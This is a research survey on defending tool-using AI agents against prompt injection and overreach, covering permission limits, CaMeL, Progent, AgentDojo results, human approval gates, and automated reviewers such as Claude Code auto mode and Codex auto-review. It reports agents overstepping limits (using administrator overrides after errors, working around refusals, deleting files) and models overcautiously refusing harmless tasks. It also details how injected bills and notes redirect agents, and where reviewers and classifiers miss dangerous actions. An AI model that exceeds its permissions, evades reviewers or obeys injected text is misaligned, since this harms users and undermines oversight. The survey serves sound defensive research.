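O'Reilly's article proposes granting permission for each action and withdrawing it immediately afterwards. An agent might read documents freely but have to request access each time it queries a company database. This shortens the time in which an attacker can misuse a permission, but something still has to decide whether each request is legitimate. Progent has the same difficulty. It can narrow permissions automatically, but when the email from Alice calls for new tools, it has to ask an approver, who may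 be deceived. The Frontier Model Forum treats permissions that adapt to the task as an open research problem, and notes that revoking access after each use is inconvenient for recurring work such as daily calendar updates.

Ji and colleagues restrict how information may move, which avoids having to predict the task. Their system labels each agent, tool and database, tracks the path information takes between them, and applies fixed rules to that path. For example, a rule could prevent a message left by a house guest from leading an agent to unlock the front door, whatever else the owner has asked it to do. Someone still has to choose the labels and rules, and a rule that is too strict will block legitimate requests.

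Progent's general policies are a simpler but partial answer. They apply to every task, and no policy written for a particular task can override what they forbid. A company can forbid its assistant from editing bank details without knowing what people will ask it to do. General policies don't resolve what to do about permissions that only some tasks need, such as sending email. For those, the company has to accept a less useful agent or rely on someone to judge each request.

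## Tests of restricted agents: attacks stopped and tasks lost

Restricting an agent can block legitimate work as well as attacks, so researchers need to measure both. Most use AgentDojo or a test built on it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces, for office work, Slack messages, travel booking and banking, with 97 ordinary tasks. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. The test plants an attacker's instruction in the data a tool returns, such as an order to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing tasks with attackers' goals gave 629 attack cases in the first version.

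Ordinary code then checks the simulated bank account or mailbox to see whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's, or both, or neither. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. The test's three scores are the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed during an attack, and the attack success rate.

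A low attack success rate means little without the task completion rate. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an extreme case from AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. CaMeL, which checks where data came from before each tool call, stopped every attack on every model tested, but none of the models completed a single task. In *CT0* (2026), one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, while completed harmless tasks fell from 23 to 13 out of 32. An agent can also appear secure because it is reluctant to act. In trials reported in *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded, but the agent often put off financial actions when the details were incomplete.

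### Function limits enforced by seL4

Alhindi also used AgentDojo to test agents on the seL4 kernel. The agents used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Alhindi ran the banking and Slack suites three times each, with 249 attack cases and 37 tasks without an attack, in three configurations:

- AgentDojo's standard software, with every function available.
- An seL4 compartment, with every function available.
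- An seL4 compartment, with only the functions that the task needed.

Moving the agent to seL4 made little difference by itself. In the middle configuration, which used seL4 but left every function available, attacks succeeded in 48% of cases (358 of 747), compared with 52% on the standard software. Limiting the functions reduced this to 7% (52 of 747). An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's goal. In individual runs on seL4, the rate was 46% to 49% without the limits and 6% to 7% with them.

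| On seL4 | Every function | Only the functions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded by fooling the model | 48% | 7% |
| Attacks that succeeded when a script replaced the model | Almost 100% | 27% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 46% | 43% |

Alhindi describes the drop in completed tasks as not significant, and chance could explain it. But 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real effect, and the best estimate is still a drop of ten percentage points. Some tasks can fail because the model still saw descriptions of every function and tries to use one it doesn't have.

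All the remaining attacks used functions that the user's own task required. About half sent money to the attacker through the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill. Stopping these attacks would require a rule restricting who can be paid or a check on where the account number came from.

The 7% also depends partly on the model's behaviour. Of the 358 attacks that succeeded with every function available, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a function they needed. Another 90 failed without such a refusal, for example because the model ignored the instruction that time. Alhindi therefore replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. The limits stopped 181 of the 248 attacks that the script could otherwise complete, and the other 67 (27%) succeeded. The 27% is the relevant figure for a company worried about an attacker who fully controls its agent.

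### Separating approval from execution

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) divides the work among four roles. A planner proposes an action, a gate allows or blocks it, an executor carries it out and an auditor reviews the records. Jing tested this design on 313 prepared cases, mostly commands and requests to a computer, so the main experiment involved no language model. The attack success rate is measured on 117 forbidden commands, disguised to get past the rules.

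Without any controls, 98.3% of these commands succeeded. The gate and its supporting checks reduced this to 30.8%, and adding an operating-system sandbox reduced it to 7.7%. The full system also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%), because the gate allowed work in some folders that the sandbox did not.

The last stage relied on a simplified model of the sandbox. The model originally blocked 11 harmless tasks, but Jing removed five from the count because the model had misclassified reads as writes. Jing then ran 94 of the attack commands on the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. That is close to the modelled rate, but the model and the real sandbox often gave different results for individual commands. One command deleted a file on another drive, which the sandbox should have prevented.

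The study also shows how separation of duties can fail in software. Jing's first version checked a description of the approved action but not the file it would run, so an attacker could get approval for a harmless file and then replace it. Checking the file's contents again just before execution raised the share of attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3% across 31 cases of attacks on approvals. An accounts department has the same weakness if a clerk can change the account number after a manager approves the payment.

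### CaMeL and Progent after 2025

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original 2025 tests of CaMeL, in which it was much more secure on AgentDojo than filtering tools or rewording prompts, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. Progent, another 2025 system, checks each tool call against a list of rules. Ma and colleagues re-tested both systems and eight other defences against an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrote each attack over six rounds based only on how often earlier versions had worked.

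Against this attacker, an undefended agent using GPT-4o mini failed in 52.4% of cases. PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on the same model, now let through 28.0%. In one case, the planted text was an ordinary bill stating that the payee's account had changed, much like the thief's email to the accounts clerk. Nothing in it looked like an instruction. Progent let through 7.7%, because its rules restrict the payment itself and do not depend on how the bill is worded.

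Progent's effect on task completion depended heavily on the tasks. On AgentDojo, it lowered the completion rate by at most seven percentage points. On AgentDyn, the two tested models completed 46.7% and 36.7% of tasks without Progent, and each completed fewer than 7% with it. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall on AgentDojo, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

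ROPE, a 2026 system that blocks sensitive values unless they come from the user, may offer a better balance. It also lost at most seven points on AgentDojo, and was the only effective defence without a substantial loss on AgentDyn. But several of the researchers who ran this comparison also designed ROPE.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models and with teams of agents. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents under a coordinator and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent copied hostile text into its instructions to another, and the second agent treated that text as its user's request. An extended version of CaMeL, which passes such text separately from the instructions, stopped every attack.

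Task losses were higher on a separate set of 112 professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the extension reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. This suggests that stronger models lose less from having to write a plan before seeing the data, although five models are too few to establish a trend. One of CaMeL's developers co-wrote this study.

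Ji and colleagues' system restricts how information moves between agents and tools. They report a 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo and a second benchmark. In separate tests of ordinary work, their system completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while IsolateGPT, an earlier design, lost up to 34% of tasks in the same comparison.

There is much less evidence for Conflux, the system in which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt require everyone who influenced an action to have permission to take it. They report no attack success rate, and an agent in their read-only AgentDojo runs could record no violations because it never tried to change anything. To measure how much legitimate work the system refuses, they used 351 invented cases and no language model. The system should have allowed the work in 208 of these cases. It refused 35 of the 208, or 17%, when its records showed only who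 might have written each document, and none when they showed who actually had. With either kind of record, it blocked all 48 cases in which checking only the requester's permission would have allowed an unauthorised action. The amount of legitimate work refused therefore depends largely on how well a company records who wrote what.

### Agents that take more access than they need

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, found that an agent can exceed its task even when no one attacks it, contrary to what Ji and colleagues assume. They gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks with no attacker. Each task came with three limited tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six was enough to complete it. The first call to each limited tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

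Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models did this more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one limited tool and in 35 after trying two. A model trying to enrol a student in a course received a "please retry" message and used an administrator's override instead.

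These rates come from a deliberately difficult test in which the limited tools always failed at first and the powerful ones never did. The rates still matter for security because an agent that habitually uses an administrator's tools needs access to them, and an attacker who takes over the agent gets that access too.

Yang and colleagues prompted models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before choosing a stronger one. This helped, but less so once the limited tools began to fail. Prompting looked less effective in Jing's study, which instructed three models to require approval before any dangerous action, then showed them 59 disguised commands. Claude Opus 5 let through 53, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. However, Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that the agent might approve its own request. About a third of GPT-6 Astra's answers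 across all cases were such requests, so a person who answered them could have stopped some of the commands.

Training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues rewarded models for finishing tasks with limited tools, which reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use of powerful tools from 64.9% to 27.0% with little loss of general ability. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports a different test, in which training a small model on 1,500 tasks reduced its use of excess authority from 4.56% to 0.79% of events. Training has to target this habit specifically. When Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, one model became much safer by the usual measure, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

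Neither study tested enforcement outside the model, but its effect in Yang's scenarios is easy to work out. If the company withheld the three powerful tools, their use would fall to zero, and the agent could still finish by retrying a limited one. In real work, nobody can be sure in advance that the limited tools will be enough. When they aren't, a firm limit prevents the agent from finishing, whereas a trained model could still use the stronger tool. Enforcement and training are useful together because training makes an agent less likely to waste effort on blocked calls.

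### How far the results apply

The result depends heavily on who writes the permissions. Alhindi took them from AgentDojo's reference solutions, which list the functions each task requires. A company has no such list, and Alhindi expects that people who set permissions before knowing the task would grant more and let more attacks through.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can now work out permissions from the text of each task, which was impractical for human employees. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this text can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may call for more access than the user intended. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users. Few of the tests described here measure all three.

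Simulated tasks may also be more clearly defined than real ones. Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user specified the whole task, but in 87.5% when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". Only 4 of the 57 AgentDojo tasks they used left the choice open in this way, so the average is weak evidence about assistants with broad instructions. Progent kept the attack success rate low on these tasks too, but often by restricting the agent to reading.

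AgentDojo's fixed attacks are also too weak to tell the newest models apart. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for most of the 12.9% average. Without any defence, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 isn't immune, because adaptive attackers in larger tests have succeeded against every leading model tested. They also found that Fable 5 often refused harmless AgentDojo tasks, possibly because it associated the setting with attacks, so its scores are a poor guide to ordinary work.

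Even the adaptive test by Ma and colleagues gave the attacker only six rounds and no knowledge of the defence. They cite other work in which attackers who knew the defence and had ample computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences. The attack success rates that Ma and colleagues measured are therefore minimum estimates of what a determined attacker could achieve.

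Most of these researchers tested systems they had designed themselves, and Jing also wrote the benchmark. Designers tend to think of the attacks their system was built to stop, and they know how to configure it well. This doesn't make the results wrong, and several of the papers report failures in detail. But Progent's collapse on AgentDyn shows that results can change greatly when other researchers choose the tasks.

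### Why a proof and a low attack rate are different claims

A proof about permitted actions covers untried attacks if its assumptions hold, while an attack success rate covers only the models and attacks tested. Either can be reassuring when the other is not. In Alhindi's experiment, the kernel blocked all 2,095 forbidden calls that the fooled model attempted, yet 7% of attacks succeeded through permitted calls. None of the 949 attacks on undefended GPT-5.5 succeeded, although no permission limit was in place to stop the model if it had obeyed one. Zero successes in 949 attacks is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and that bound applies only to attacks like those tested.

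The proof for Conflux shows what such a guarantee requires. It assumes that:

- every action passes through the permission check;
- the system records everyone whose input influenced the model;
- the software applies the rule correctly;
- the agent carries out exactly the action that the system checked, under current permissions;
- the list of people who influenced the action is complete enough to contain at least one name and no unknown authors.

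If all five hold, the agent cannot break Conflux's rule, even if the model obeys every hostile instruction. The proof doesn't establish that a payment's amount or recipient is right.

The second assumption is especially hard to guarantee. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who controls a message gateway, forwards a genuine message from one person and holds back another that contradicts it. The genuine author appears in the record but the attacker does not, so the proof no longer applies. A thief could do this to an accounts agent by letting through a supplier's real payment request but blocking the later message cancelling it.

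Tests can reveal where software fails to meet such assumptions. Jing's benchmark exposed four defects that design reviews had missed, including one that let an attacker use the same approval twice. Another made the system stricter than intended, so it did not show up in the overall attack figures.

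## Human approval gates and automated reviewers: design and experiments

Permission limits cannot stop an attack that uses only the actions an agent's task requires, such as getting a bill-paying agent to pay the wrong account. Developers often cover this gap with an approval gate, which pauses the agent until a person allows the proposed action. Some now use an automated reviewer instead, usually a second language model that allows or blocks each action.

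### From proposed action to decision

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, offers both human approval and an automated reviewer. The agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and ordinary software decides which of these actions need approval. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the software prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, it first applies any rules the user or employer has written to allow, forbid or always require the user's approval for particular actions. It then lets the agent read files and edit the current project, with some exceptions, and sends nearly everything else to the automated reviewer.

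According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox but needs approval to go beyond it, for example to write to another folder or contact a blocked website.

A basic approval prompt describes the action in one line, while a fuller one shows the exact command, the user's original instructions or the agent's earlier steps. The description may come from the agent itself, and a deceived agent can make a harmful action sound routine. Anthropic tells users who review a blocked action to judge it by the command rather than the description, "which Claude or the tool wrote".

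Even the exact command may reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of an approval prompt for running a Python setup script. The command looks ordinary, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

Once the approver agrees, the software has to run exactly what they saw, or an attacker could swap the action after approval. When a Codex user overrides a refusal, for instance, the approval allows only one retry of that exact action.

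A refusal usually goes back to the agent, which looks for another way to finish the task. The new method may be safer, or it may get around the refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests and watched the agent try a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit they had tried to set.

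Both products therefore count refusals by the automated reviewer. Claude Code returns to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Codex tells the agent not to use a workaround to get the same result, and interrupts it after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

### Whose belief matters

An approval gate arguably does not depend on recognising deception when the agent is the one deceived. Suppose an accounts agent completely believes a thief's email and proposes to change a supplier's bank details. The software holds the change until someone answers, and the details stay the same if nobody does. The approver may not have read the email, and may know something the thief cannot alter, such as that the supplier's director called yesterday and mentioned no new bank.

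But the pause alone prevents nothing, because the change goes through as soon as someone clicks "allow". NIST stopped accepting compare-and-approve sign-in prompts for a similar reason.

An approval gate depends on the approver recognising deception unless approval requires something a deceptive request can't supply, such as an account number obtained by callback. Most gates require only a click, so their value depends on how often people notice a harmful request.

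### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on human approval gates. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a prepared test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring.

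Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer used in auto mode, which Anthropic calls a classifier, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
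|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either the person or the classifier had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier would have stopped alone.

The table also suggests that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught six, and a shortfall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. This overlap matters because a second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first.

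Testers also got worse during the session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention when an agent asks people to approve many mostly harmless actions. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50, so part of the fall could reflect differences between testers.

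Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working in their own codebases, so they may have taken less care than people whose own work was at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The published results include no false-alarm rate. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so interpreting the 89% requires separate data on harmless actions.

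### Better results in smaller experiments

People did better in two other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or reject every action allowed 96 of 238 such actions (40%).

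Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not require but many travellers might welcome. Excluding that request, the approval rate falls to 32%.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied what the approver needs to see. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the agent is allowed to send files, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

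Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| Information in the prompt | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
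| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Extra information accounts for most of the improvement, while the benefit of reorganising it is less certain. After adjustment, the consequence statement reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, seven of 30 harmful requests were approved with each prompt.

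Testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of dangerous commands, far more than the volunteers did even with the least informative prompt. One likely reason is that Anthropic's testers saw dangerous requests less often. Half of Hossain's requests were harmful, as were seven of Yan's 18, whereas Anthropic's testers faced only one planted command per session. Dangerous requests are also rare in ordinary work, so Anthropic's experiment is probably the better guide to how people handle routine prompts. The other two suggest what people can do when they expect trouble.

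### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

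When Claude Code presents a plan for the whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of them probably want a different design rather than having a safety concern, but the rejection rate shows that people do engage with plans.

Many users also remove the gate. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written at least one allow-rule that lets it run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. Anthropic puts rules that allow every command at 5%, and rules that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python at another 43%. The second kind is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

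OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority allowed all commands beginning with "python". One person had given permanent permission to start another copy of Codex with its checks disabled.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect on files clear (some incidents involved both). *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver work.

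### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a two-stage review. In the first stage, a language model gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides.

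An action therefore has to fail both stages to be blocked. Compared with the first stage alone, this reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

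The second stage reduces mistaken blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but makes the miss rate much higher on real overreaching actions. Those actions came from sessions in which Anthropic's employees had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it with a claim such as "the user already approved this". Anthropic also withholds the results of the agent's tools, where hostile text usually enters. If a web page instructs the agent to send its passwords to an outside address, the classifier receives the proposed action but not the page, and has to judge only whether the user asked for that action.

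If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or guessed it, because it doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic tried including them, but the classifier then did worse on the overreaching actions. Withholding the user's messages as well as the explanations and tool results reduced misses further, but the classifier began to block things users had plainly requested.

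OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, by contrast, reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, and can occasionally look up missing facts. This gives it more context but also exposes it to more text an attacker could have written.

The Codex reviewer also has fewer actions to check, because most stay inside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injection attempts in three attack categories.

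### Outside tests of auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for two weeks by inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of those attacks to strengthen auto mode's classifier, and Apollo then retested it, including on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

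This is evidence that the improvement extends beyond the attacks Anthropic studied. But the attacks were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises questions for anyone building such a reviewer, including what counts as a user's authorisation and whether the reviewer should intervene when the agent writes a risky change or only when it runs it.

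Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. These repeated attempts provide less evidence about new attacks than 720 different scenarios would. With a sample of 72 scenarios, the result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new ones.

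The result is also weak evidence about the classifier, because attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average without any added safeguards, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. The comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence about the value of a reviewer. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with its automated reviewer. The test left out some browser safeguards that both companies normally provide.

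*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack in late August 2026 that often got past auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports three or four successes in five runs, depending on the version. Samples that small can't establish a success rate, but they show that zero successes in 720 attempts did not mean immunity.

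Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which could explain the difference.

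### When nobody has stated the limit

Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined in March, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this problem independently on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Their 128 tasks had deliberately incomplete instructions. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. If the agent then proposes to delete a colleague's files, the reviewer should block the deletion.

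The automated reviewers usually approved actions that went beyond the intended scope. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 such actions (54%), Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's 78 of 84 (93%). Stronger models did not solve the problem. One seemed to help Claude Code, but only because it refused to answer in the second stage, which the software treats as a block. The same model also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another test, up from 23.

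Of the 143 actions beyond the intended scope, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing limits, such as a rule that only a named person's files could be deleted, the reviewers missed between 8% and 26% of these actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones than before. The agents proposed no actions outside the scope in 384 new runs with the limits stated.

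These results are consistent with the 89% in Anthropic's experiment. The planted commands there were clearly dangerous, whereas deleting a colleague's old files is wrong only because a rule forbids it. No reviewer, human or automated, can reliably enforce a rule it has not been given. However, the added limits came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions may not be.

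Stating the limit did not remove every error. In one run, the Codex reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and still approved 16 of them. In explaining nearly all of these, it mentioned that the damage would be small or reversible.

### The objection to probabilistic protection

In March, Willison (2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*) objected that AI-based safeguards are "non-deterministic by nature". He prefers a sandbox that restricts file access and network connections by fixed rules. By August, he accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). But he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier missed and asked for more independent tests.

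A reviewer that stops 89% of dangerous commands greatly reduces the damage from an agent that occasionally makes an honest mistake, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had an 11% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. Pausing after three blocks in a row limits the number of attempts, but the chance that at least one of the first three succeeded would still be about 30%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who understands the reviewer will choose commands that it is likely to miss.

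Anthropic argues that a classifier that misses 11% is a large improvement on current practice, because users approve nearly everything and a quarter of sessions start with no prompts at all. Its documentation still states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Trębacz and colleagues similarly say that Codex's reviewer should not be treated as a guarantee, and that testers misled it into approving commands.

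Both positions are reasonable and compatible. The classifier recognises harmful actions better than a tired person does, but it still has to recognise them, whereas a sandbox works whether or not anyone recognises the attack. If a company can specify what the agent should never reach, Willison's preference for a sandbox is safer, and the classifier can review the actions that the sandbox has to allow.

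Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers rely on, even though people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in one experiment. The testers in that experiment saw routine prompts in unfamiliar code, whereas an engineer reviewing a rare change to a live database knows the system and has a reason to look closely. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when working on production systems, and another at the self-driving company Nuro who reviews messages to colleagues. These accounts come from customers Anthropic chose to feature, and nobody has measured how many errors such reviews catch.

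### Designing a gate that people can use

Approvers should get fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models an approver whose reliability, r(ℓ), falls as the number of requests ℓ grows. A dangerous action gets through if the software doesn't request approval for it, or if the approver reviews it and misses the danger, which happens with probability 1 − r(ℓ). Requesting approval more often lets fewer dangerous actions skip review but makes each review less reliable. In Anthropic's experiment, r was about 0.17 early in the session and 0.05 after 50 prompts.

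The best way to reduce approval requests is to let routine work run within limits that keep it from doing much harm. OpenAI advises Codex users who see too many requests to adjust the sandbox before configuring the reviewer to approve more. The adjustments should be narrow, such as allowing one test command rather than every Python program.

A run of clean approvals is a poor reason to remove a gate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a rule that lets an agent act alone after ten approvals without a failure. If the true failure rate were ε, the chance of N clean trials would be (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% with N = 10 gives ε = 25.9%, so ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate of about one in four. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take 299 clean approvals. Even then, the record would only cover the agent's behaviour under review, and the agent may behave differently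 once the gate is removed.

Reviewing a whole plan can replace many small decisions and shows the reviewer how the steps fit together. But the approved plan has to limit the agent's later actions. When a Claude Code user approves a plan, the session moves to a mode such as auto mode, which evaluates each action separately. A stricter design would use ordinary software to block any step outside the approved plan, much as CaMeL's interpreter runs only the program written at the start.

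The description in an approval prompt should come from outside the agent. In the system that Hossain and colleagues tested, a separate program records what the agent does and traces which data went into each file. The prompt can then show that a report contains raw invoice rows even if the agent calls it a summary. In tests without people, the program detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so the prompt would not have warned users about the rest. The description must also be easy to check. *Are You Sure?* (2026), which studied how susceptible 303 people were to deception through an agent, recommends warnings that interrupt the user and take little effort to verify.

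Some actions should be blocked without giving the user an option to approve them. Claude Code's deny rules block matching actions in every mode, including the one without permission prompts. An instruction in conversation is less reliable because the software may drop it when shortening a long conversation. For example, if the user types "don't push" to stop the agent from sending code to the shared repository, the classifier that reviews the agent's actions treats this as a limit, but the message may later be lost.

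Rules that match the text of a command can also miss variants of it. A rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push" misses the same command with an option inserted between the two words. Not giving the agent credentials for the shared store would close that gap.

People may be reluctant to set such prohibitions. Yan let one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Their "never" rules stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered. Overall, the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed each action individually. An employer that wants firm limits should probably set them itself.

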